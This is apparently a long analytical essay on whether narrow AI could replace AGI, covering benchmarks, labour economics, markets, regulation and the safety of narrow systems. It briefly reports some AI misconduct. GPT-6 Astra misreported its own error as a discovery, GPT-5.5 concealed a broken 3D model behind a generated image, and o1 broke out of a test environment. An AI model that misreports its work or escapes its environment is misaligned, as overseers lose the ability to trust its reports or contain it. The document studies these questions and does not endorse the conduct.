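### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes between skill at a task and efficiency in acquiring new skills, and thinks only the second is intelligence. His reason is that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. With enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a system can become excellent at a task without being able to learn anything else. In simplified form, his measure of intelligence is an average, over some chosen range of tasks, of

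difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a new card game with a difficulty of 10 and reach the same standard, so that anyone who only watched them play would think them equal. The first started with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needed 3 units of practice, so it scores 10/(2 + 3) = 2. The second started with 10 units of knowledge and needed 90 units of practice, so it scores 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1.

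The distinction explains why so many people mistakenly saw intelligence in chess programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could probably have learned something else. The same inference fails for a chess program. In Chollet's view, people who make it confuse a process with its product, because the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program.

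Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if the task as originally specified is all that anybody wants done. A hospital that needs scans read can buy a program that reads them well and ignore how intelligent it is. He thinks skill is the wrong measure when a system has to handle situations its makers did not plan for, or adapt to a changed task without their help. Narrow systems can therefore cover a fixed list of needs, but someone who can adapt to new situations has to keep buying new systems as those needs change.

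In a 1958 passage that Chollet quotes, the computer scientist Richard Friedberg wrote that to make a machine that can practise a profession or direct an organisation, we must either reduce the activity to an exact science or build a machine that works "without being told precisely how". De Prony's mathematicians had reduced calculating logarithms to an exact science, but nobody has done the same for managing a flooded hospital.

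Chollet's paper also introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which tests learning instead of stored skill. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a person or an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the actions needed to work out what to do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 people on the benchmark's 135 environments. It also gives the foundation's definition of AGI, a system that can learn like a human.

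General models improved very quickly on this test. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Other recent models still score near the bottom. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 per cent on the first version of ARC, which consists of fixed puzzles, but only 2.82 per cent on the third.

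The score also depends on what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that some general models can now learn unfamiliar puzzles about as efficiently as people, so people are no longer the only candidates for handling tasks that narrow systems don't cover. It is weaker evidence that these models could handle a flood or an angry customer. If developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, by Chollet's reasoning part of the score reflects that training rather than the ability to learn something new.

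### Nilsson's employment test

In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His test would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Several thousand unrelated programs, one for each job, could pass this test, but Nilsson advised against building them. He wanted researchers to start with one system that had extensive built-in abilities, including learning, and then teach it any of the thousands of jobs people do.

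Nilsson's advice makes sense if teaching a system a new job costs much less than building a program for it. Suppose a program for one job costs 100 units, while a teachable system costs 10,000 units plus 1 for each job it learns. Separate programs are cheaper for up to 101 jobs. For 5,000 jobs, they cost 500,000 units and the teachable system costs 15,000. The advantage would disappear if teaching a job cost nearly as much as writing a program for it. But developers who fine-tune a foundation model for each new product are in effect following his advice.

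The requirements for passing the employment test change as the list of jobs changes. A collection of programs that could do every job on the 2005 list would have needed additions by 2015.

### How fast does new work appear?

About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. The four economists compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's list of job titles. The additions include wind turbine technicians and sommeliers.

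The method can count old work as new, since waiters were recommending wine long before "sommelier" was added to the list of titles. The 60 per cent figure also covers 78 years. If the turnover was steady, only about 1.2 per cent of employment moved into new titles each year, which seems slow enough for engineers to keep up with. On the other hand, a job can keep its title while almost all its tasks change, as a secretary's did between 1940 and 2018.

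Autor and his co-authors also used patents to separate technologies that automate an occupation's work from those that extend what its workers can produce. New job titles appeared mostly where technology extended people's work. They also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980 than before, while the increase in demand from technologies that extend work had not grown.

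Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this contest in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They arrange tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the rest, so when machines are the cheaper option the share of tasks left to people is

N − I

When N is 10 and I is 9.4, people do 60 per cent of the tasks. If engineers automate more tasks and I rises to 9.6, people's share falls to 40 per cent. If businesses then create new tasks and N rises to 10.2, the share returns to 60 per cent, and the oldest tasks at the bottom of the line disappear. The model also tends to restore the balance, because when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines and inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable.

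The model makes the objection to narrow AI precise. Machines could cover 95 per cent of the tasks that existed ten years ago and still leave people a constant share of today's. But that conclusion depends on people being better than machines at new tasks. This was a safe assumption for most of the period Autor and his co-authors studied, because machines could not learn a task until somebody had defined it. If a machine could pick up a new task as quickly as a person, I would rise along with N, and the model would no longer guarantee people a share.

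AI appears to be changing what people ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Both companies profit from such projects, so independent data would be more convincing. New combinations are difficult for narrow systems even when every part is familiar, because the parts still have to fit together.

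### Could builders keep up?

Whether narrow machines can keep up with new tasks depends on how long each machine takes to build. If people need machines for 50 new tasks a year and each machine takes two years to build, about 100 tasks are waiting at any time. If each takes two weeks, about two are waiting. The backlog is the rate at which new tasks arrive multiplied by the build time, so a short enough build time can keep the backlog small at almost any rate.

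AI has already shortened some of the steps. A language model can write the code for a new tool in minutes, and Drexler's proposal relies on a service that trains other services on demand. In both cases, the speed comes from a system with broad abilities. Without a general model, engineers have to gather data on each new task and train a system from scratch, which takes longer.

Some of the delay is also outside the builders' control, because a system that learns from past cases can't exist before there are any. In the first weeks of a new disease, no hospital has 50,000 labelled scans of it. A doctor can begin with a handful of patients and what she knows about similar diseases. Efficiency in Chollet's sense matters most at this stage and less once data have accumulated. It would therefore be reasonable for something general to handle each task while it is new and for a narrow system to take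 over once it is routine.

No one would build a system for a task that happens only once, because even a very cheap system isn't worth building if specifying the task takes longer than doing it.

### Is adaptability generality under another name?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject AGI as a goal, point out that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing a machine on one skill after another would never end. They therefore measure their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", by how fast a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's measure, but unlike him they don't want to use human performance as the standard, since machines that improve by playing against themselves can surpass us without imitating us.

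This looks a lot like reintroducing generality after rejecting it. A system that could quickly learn any useful task could evacuate the hospital, and few people who want AGI are asking for more than that ability to learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing only about a word. They answer that words matter when they define the goal of an entire field. They think calling human-like intelligence "general" hides how such a system could be built and encourages researchers to copy people when machines could do useful things that people can't. Their own goal covers only useful tasks, so they don't promise a machine that can learn anything, but they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

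These are fair reasons for choosing a different name, but they don't make the goal narrow. Speed can't be the whole measure. Suppose system A can learn any of ten tasks in a day, and system B can learn any of 10,000 tasks in a week. Someone facing an unpredictable future would nearly always prefer B, even though A learns faster. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to agree, because when they introduce adaptability they include the range of tasks a system can learn as well as the time it takes. A measure that includes range also measures generality in the sense that matters for replacing people.

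Their answer is more substantial on design. They doubt that any single model will adapt as people do, and expect adaptation to need a hierarchy of different models. The system that folds proteins could therefore remain separate from the one that folds laundry, but something must be able to produce either one quickly. They recommend two broad components for this. The first is *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of a video. They value it because it can supply "generic knowledge" for many tasks. The second is *world models*, internal simulations that let a system try out a plan before acting on it.

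Their proposal therefore fits the single-system reading of "without AGI" if several models share the adapting. It conflicts with the construction reading, and it would also conflict with the collective reading if the collection adapted as well as they hope.

### How much can general models do now?

General models can't yet do everything, so the objection about unforeseen tasks doesn't settle the matter in their favour. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

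*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported results for slightly older models in October. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. A score is the share of the requirements that a piece of work satisfies, not the share of the work that AI can do, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. As with the 20 tasks, but on a smaller scale, one serious failure can spoil a report that is otherwise fine.

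One of those failures shows how hard it can be to notice a gap. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what the models could do. An employee who made the first mistake would probably have been suspicious of the result.

Epoch's results make the models look slightly worse than they are, because a task leaves the test once AI can do it. Hong and colleagues dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch had already automated part of it. A test that keeps losing its easiest tasks could show no successes for years while the models did more and more of the office's work.

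The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, comes closer to Nilsson's idea. In October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of a set of real freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the 240 projects came from professionals on Upwork, who had typically spent 11.5 hours on each and charged $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

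| When reported | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the last figure, which comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's comparison, two other leading models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21 per cent. The best score doubled roughly every three months over the year, but it can't keep doing so for much longer because two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent.

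Many of these projects are tasks that nobody would build a system for. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, along with realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

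Each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs for jobs such as 3D design and sound editing. A general model read the client's request and operated these narrow tools, much as a freelancer would. The results therefore support combining general and narrow systems. They don't show how a collection of only narrow systems would perform, and it is hard to see how such a collection would start on the ring.

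The July results also count against a popular use of the 0.95^20 calculation. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that language models are brittle on long tasks because their errors compound. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, which is again about 36 per cent for 20 steps with a 5 per cent error rate. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success was no lower on projects that take people longer, and if anything was slightly higher. Current models can finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe a short piece of music. Hours of human work are only a rough guide to the number of steps a model takes, and an agent that checks its work can repair an error before it spreads. The calculation assumes a chance of failure at each step and assumes that the steps are independent,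 and both assumptions need testing.

Checking was difficult for AI as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes some of the skills GPT-5.5 lacked. The person who fills the gaps may therefore still be needed to inspect work even after machines can attempt every task.

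The 41.3 per cent figure applies only to projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, all with a written brief and a finished product that evaluators can inspect. Scale Labs excluded physical labour, work whose results take a long time to appear, and work that involves direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. The figure therefore does not measure the share of human work that AI can do.

### When people want a person

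Some clients would reject even excellent work from a machine because they want a person to do it. Chess engines have been far stronger than Magnus Carlsen for his whole career, but audiences still watch him play. A patient may want to hear bad news from someone who could receive such news herself, and a defendant may want to be judged by people.

Needs that only a person can meet are not a reason to prefer AGI to narrow systems, because no improvement in AI would cover them. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks that people need done require a person, coverage stops at 90 per cent for AGI as well as narrow AI.

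The size of the exception is uncertain, because people's preferences depend on the alternatives. A parent who insists on a human tutor at £40 an hour may accept a machine tutor that is free and available at midnight. Human operators used to connect telephone calls, and few people now wish for them back. A service that people currently provide does not necessarily need a person.

Where the preference does last, it helps the case for narrow AI. A care worker whom residents want for her company is already in the building when the medication program recommends an absurd dose or water comes under the door. She can handle problems too rare to justify hiring someone, so the care home doesn't need a general AI for them. An unstaffed warehouse or a power station at night has no such worker on hand.

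## Would developers and markets stop at narrow systems?

Even if narrow AI could cover nearly all human needs, companies might still build general systems to sell. For example, the owner of an unstaffed warehouse might buy one to deal with burst pipes and other surprises, even if narrow systems do everything else. Only one developer needs to expect a profit for a general system to be built.

### Drexler's case against AGI agents

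Drexler thinks there are surprisingly weak practical reasons for building an AGI agent, meaning a single system that can improve itself and pursues goals in the world. In his 2019 report, he answers two common arguments that developers will inevitably build one.

The first argument is that AI capable of improving AI would turn into such an agent almost by itself. Drexler replies that AI research consists of many different tasks, such as designing and testing networks, and separate systems can do these without any of them modifying itself.

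The other argument is that an AGI agent would be too valuable to forgo. Drexler replies that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Customers will keep wanting new services, but he argues that a service that develops other services can supply them. He accepts that curiosity and old ambitions will make some people want an AGI agent anyway, but denies that the stronger motives of military and economic competition and human welfare require one.

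This argument is partly true by definition, because Drexler defines his services as together being as general as any AGI agent, so an agent can't offer anything they lack. But actual buyers have to choose between an agent and the services available at the time, which may have gaps between them.

Drexler expects AGI agents to arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want one and AI services that can build almost anything could also build an AGI agent. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were worth more than services, but he again thought people would probably develop such agents.

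One reader of his 2023 review replied that an owner would pay a great deal for a system told simply to earn money, with little or no supervision. A translation service only translates the documents it is given, while an open-ended agent could find that a local festival has no T-shirts, then order and sell some while its owner slept. Drexler could answer that another service might suggest ten business plans for the owner to choose from, but the owner would then have to read ten plans every week, and some people would pay to avoid that.

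The same reader pointed out that such a system might enrich its owner without producing anything useful for anyone else. Drexler could therefore be right that society gains little from AGI agents but wrong about demand for them, because individual buyers decide what sells.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case that markets will prefer agents. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, who argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which route scores best and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result. Karnofsky considered it reassuring that developers can separate calculation from action, but this also means that a developer who has built a good tool has already done much of the work of building an agent.

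Gwern argues first that people slow machines down. Suppose a program takes five minutes to plan a delivery route and a clerk takes another five to approve it. If the program becomes k times faster, each route takes

5/k + 5 minutes

Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 5.5. Even an infinitely fast program would leave the clerk's 5 minutes, so the company can at most double its speed while the clerk approves every route. As the program gets faster, the clerk accounts for a growing share of the total time, and the company gains more by removing the clerk. Gwern's own example is high-speed share trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to firms that did not.

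People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing and people picked from their suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand.

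Many jobs are not much like trading or chess. If a hospital takes a week to arrange an operation, removing a doctor's five-minute check shortens the process by about 0.05 per cent. The check probably also catches some errors. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the economic pressure to adopt them will always be there.

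His second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a machine has 1,024 heat settings, and plastic melts at some unknown setting and every one above it. A program that chooses its own tests can find the melting point in ten by testing the middle of the remaining range and ruling out half of it each time, because 2^10 = 1,024. A program that receives results for random settings needs about 720 of them to have an even chance of including the two settings on either side of the melting point.

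AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for example, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This is true of its abilities, but a buyer might still pay more for a system that can't take harmful actions, such as emptying a bank account.

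Both arguments are about autonomy, which is different from generality. AlphaGo chose its own moves and learned from the results, but it played only Go. A trading program can act thousands of times a second but can only trade. Choosing which examples to train on also happens in the developer's laboratory, and the finished product doesn't have to act in the world.

Autonomy pushes developers towards generality when users have been handling the tasks a narrow tool can't. A hotel search tool can show a list and leave the rest to the traveller. An agent that books the room has to find the dates in an email, deal with a refused card, and ring the hotel when its website fails. As in the imaginary hospital, removing the people means replacing what they know beyond the narrow task. This matters much less in trading, where the whole job takes place inside one market.

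A tool might also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short essay, imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. The essay calls this argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one. The owner can refuse, and the argument applies only to tools that can make broad plans, which excludes a chess engine because it can only suggest chess moves.

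*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers may get agents whether they want them or not, because training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 is a general language model, so this isn't evidence that a scan reader would do anything similar. The page also explains the spread of agents more simply, saying that companies build them on purpose because users want them.

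### When is a general model cheaper?

Building costs give developers another reason to prefer general models, as with Nilsson's teachable system. If a general model costs G to build and a to adapt to each task, and a separate narrow system costs s, the general route is cheaper for n tasks when

n > G / (s − a)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a general system costs $1 billion to build (G) and $0.2 million to adapt to each task (a), while a narrow system costs $2 million per task (s). The general system saves $1.8 million on each task after the initial outlay, so it becomes cheaper overall at about 556 tasks.

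Hardly any hospital needs 556 AI systems, but a developer with customers in every industry can easily exceed that number. A hospital also doesn't have to pay the $1 billion if it can download a general model for free. It then only has to compare a with s, and using the general model is cheaper from the first task. One company's decision to build a general model therefore changes the choice for everyone else.

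The comparison leaves out running costs, which can reverse the result. A general model that costs one cent more per request costs an extra $1 million over 100 million requests. If d is the extra running cost for each task over the system's lifetime, the general route is cheaper only when

n > G / (s − a − d)

| Extra running cost per task (d) | Number of tasks at which both routes cost the same |
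|---|---|
| None | About 556 |
| $1 million | 1,250 |
| $1.7 million | 10,000 |
| $1.8 million or more | Never |

Narrow systems are therefore most likely to last in jobs that people repeat a huge number of times, such as checking card payments for fraud. General models have the advantage in the many rarer tasks, where the cost of building a system matters more.

Developers may not choose the option with the lowest total cost, because they also care about revenue. Aguirre thinks the biggest technology companies are pursuing AGI for a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. A company seeking that much revenue won't be deterred if a general model costs more than a few hundred narrow ones.

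### Small models and falling prices

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA think running costs will lead developers back to specialised models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) define a small language model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They report that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

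Proponents of small models argue that agents rarely need most of what a large model can do. An agent that processes invoices may use a language model to find the date on each one and return it in a fixed format, thousands of times a day. Developers write long instructions to keep a large general model to that job, but they could instead train a small model to do only that.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated what share of each agent's requests suitable small models could handle. The estimates were 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates a computer by looking at the screen. They are judgements based on how the agents work, and were not tested by replacing the models.

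If every request costs the same and small models are 20 times cheaper, MetaGPT's bill would fall to

0.4 + 0.6/20 = 0.43

of what it was. Even free small models couldn't cut it below 0.4, because the large model would still handle the other requests. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the requests that need a large model are likely to be the longest and most expensive ones.

Their method of switching to small models also starts with a large one. Developers run the agent on a general model and record its requests and answers. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples and removing private information, they group similar requests and fine-tune a small model for each group. The general model's records thus identify the tasks for the small models and provide their training data. Because the small models are built with the help of a general one, they fail the construction reading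 of "without AGI", but the method suggests that markets may keep using narrow systems long after general ones exist.

Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that specialised models may not get enough requests to use their servers fully. Suppose a server for a narrow model costs $1 an hour, one for a general model costs $20, and each can handle 1,000 requests an hour. The general model accepts requests of every kind, so its server is always full and each request costs 2 cents. If the narrow model's server gets only 20 requests an hour, each costs 5 cents. Belcak and colleagues think better software for sharing servers will help, but admit that the question is not settled.

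The price of general models is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question.

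At that rate, if a narrow system is 20 times cheaper than a general one of the same quality, the general system would reach the narrow system's current cost in about 14 months. The narrow system would stay cheaper for longer if the same advances also reduced its cost, as many of them probably would. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

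These prices are for answering test questions. One reader pointed out that a business using AI for useful work also pays for failed attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result, and those costs probably fall more slowly. Another noted that investors are subsidising AI companies, so some of the fall may not last. Estimates also vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another.

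Competition from cheaper models gives developers a reason to keep improving their own. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several general benchmarks. A company that stopped at today's level would soon be competing with software that people can run at home for little more than the price of electricity. Epoch AI concludes that companies have to keep building better models or offer something else, such as better connections to other products.

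### What companies sell now

OpenAI and Meta now sell general personal agents. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

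Both products fit Gwern's prediction. Search engines and chatbots already advised users on what to buy, and the companies have now added the step of buying it. The number of accounts doesn't show how much people let the agents do, though, because someone who asks Muse for a weather forecast every morning counts the same as someone who lets it run a business.

Companies still make narrow systems. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in the same year that its parent company released Gemini 4. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health has been issuing new acne prescriptions since October (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

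Nolla is gradually removing the doctor from its system's decisions, as Gwern would expect, but the system still treats only acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Regulators can accept this reduced oversight partly because the task is so limited.

The market supports both general and narrow systems, and a growing number of narrow products are probably general models with instructions and fine-tuning for one job. Businesses have good reasons to keep specialised systems where they work better or cost less, but those reasons would not make other companies stop developing general ones.

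### Proposals to stop by choice

If markets won't stop at narrow systems, governments or the companies themselves would have to choose to stop. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its job, but it is narrow, so it would face only the usual safety rules. A very capable general system that answers questions but can't act would also avoid the strictest rules, as would an assistant that acts by itself but has limited abilities.

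Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which would make developers pay for harm even if nobody can show they were careless. Every company involved in making the system would be liable, and executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Developers could escape the strictest liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He hopes most would then build safer systems.

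He would also limit computing power. No company could use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model, or run one at more than 10^20 calculations a second. These caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, makes a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks almost everything people hope to get from AI, including protein prediction and safer driving, can come from "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. He wants governments to set safety standards that AI companies must meet before they sell a product, as drug companies already must. Useful tools could meet them, but he doubts that anyone could currently show that an AGI would stay under control.

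Neither proposal would restrict the world to narrow AI as defined at the start. Aguirre would allow some general systems that count as AGI if the term is defined by the range of tasks a system can do. A personal agent like Dots is already considerably autonomous and general, so its legal status under his test would depend mostly on how capable its underlying model becomes.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November 2026, suggesting that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

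OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring a model's ability by perplexity, which is how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. A limit based on perplexity would hardly affect a chess engine or AlphaFold, which don't predict ordinary text. It would slow the development of stronger general models but would not require anyone to give up existing ones.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Gwern thinks this kind of training makes agents better than tools. If he is right, a limit on how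 well models predict text could lead companies to build models that are no less capable and act more independently.

### Could anyone enforce a limit?

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits on computing power because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments could require chips to have built-in security features, like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. These features could shut a chip down unless it regularly received a new licence, or prevent it from connecting to more than a certain number of others. A chip's rough location could also be estimated from how quickly it answered a signal, since no signal travels faster than light.

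He admits that such limits would weaken with time. The computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for general models, a system that needs 10^27 calculations today would need about 10^25 in five years, because 2.5^5 is roughly 100. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would then affect more ordinary computers. Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards makes this problem more urgent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

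Autonomy is even harder to regulate than computing power. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in whether the software displays its answer or acts on it, and a customer can often make a tool act on its answers. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do, but either change would make them less useful.

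These problems are less serious if the aim is to slow the largest companies rather than to stop every programmer. OpenAI can't sell an agent to millions of subscribers in secret, and it has enough money to be worth suing. A hobbyist who turns a downloaded model into an agent is harder to find, but probably can't afford to run thousands of copies of a leading model. Liability could therefore have a large effect on the market even if people often evaded it.

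Countries present a bigger obstacle than hobbyists. Aguirre's limits on superintelligence require at least the United States and China to decide that they don't want to build it, then agree on how to check each other. He points out that armies probably could create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but have chosen not to. But he adds that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". He expects that it would take intense campaigning or a serious AI disaster to create the political will for these limits.

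A voluntary agreement between companies, like the one Altman and Brockman propose, could start much sooner. But a company that kept to the limit would lose customers to a competitor that did not, and the agreement would not bind companies that never signed it. Kaplan's objection about manipulation also applies, because companies can trust each other's promises only if they can measure whether anyone has broken them.

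### What would people give up?

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without AGI, because biologists and physicists already exist and AI only has to give them better tools. He points out that some of the most useful systems are small by today's standards. AlphaFold, for example, needed about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, and that almost everyone would then benefit, whereas a disaster might be permanent. One objection is that people who die in the meantime would not benefit.

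Whether to delay AGI depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose AGI would save 2 million lives a year that tools could not, and the world delays it for ten years. Those 20 million deaths equal the expected loss from a 0.25 per cent chance that everyone dies in a world of 8 billion people. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore accept the delay only if they think it would reduce that chance by more than 0.25 percentage points. The number of lives saved and the length of the delay are invented, and nobody knows the real figures.

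The loss would be much larger if governments banned general models. Aguirre assumes in his estimate that people could keep using them to write, program and answer questions. Under his rules, staff at the flooded hospital could ask a general model to suggest which patients to move first, as long as the staff made the decision. If only narrow systems were allowed, the staff would have to work out the order using four programs that weren't designed to account for floods.

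## Would a world run by narrow systems be safer?

The hospital's four programs would be little help in a flood, but none of them could try to take over the hospital. The dosing program can't write software or spend money, and it has no goal beyond the next dose. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might gladly accept less useful programs to reduce that risk.

### The case for narrow systems

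Drexler makes the fullest case that separate services are safer than one general agent. Developers can restrict a neural network without understanding its inner workings. They can limit the information it receives, keep it small, clear its memory after each job, and train it only on material for its task.

Engineers can also test each narrow system by itself. If a program predicts which treatments patients would object to, engineers can compare its predictions with what thousands of patients say. An agent with the same ability and goals of its own may have a reason to mislead the testers, so good results are weaker evidence.

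Separate systems can check each other too. Suppose a program makes a dangerous error in one of every 100 bridge designs, and a second program that reviews the designs misses one dangerous error in 20. If the two fail independently, a dangerous design gets through in

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

of cases. If the reviewer always misses the errors that the designer makes, the rate stays at 1 in 100. Drexler mentions an argument that several AGIs would be in this second position, because they would share so much knowledge and so many objectives that they would be effectively copies of each other. Narrow products may have the same weakness if their makers all start from one foundation model. The construction reading of "without AGI" therefore matters for safety as well as for definitions.

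When many places use the same narrow system, its makers can also use a failure in one place to correct the system everywhere. If 10,000 hospitals use the same scan reader, and its makers correct each new fault in every copy as soon as one hospital encounters it, each hospital has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one where a given fault first appears. But all 10,000 copies have the fault until somebody notices it.

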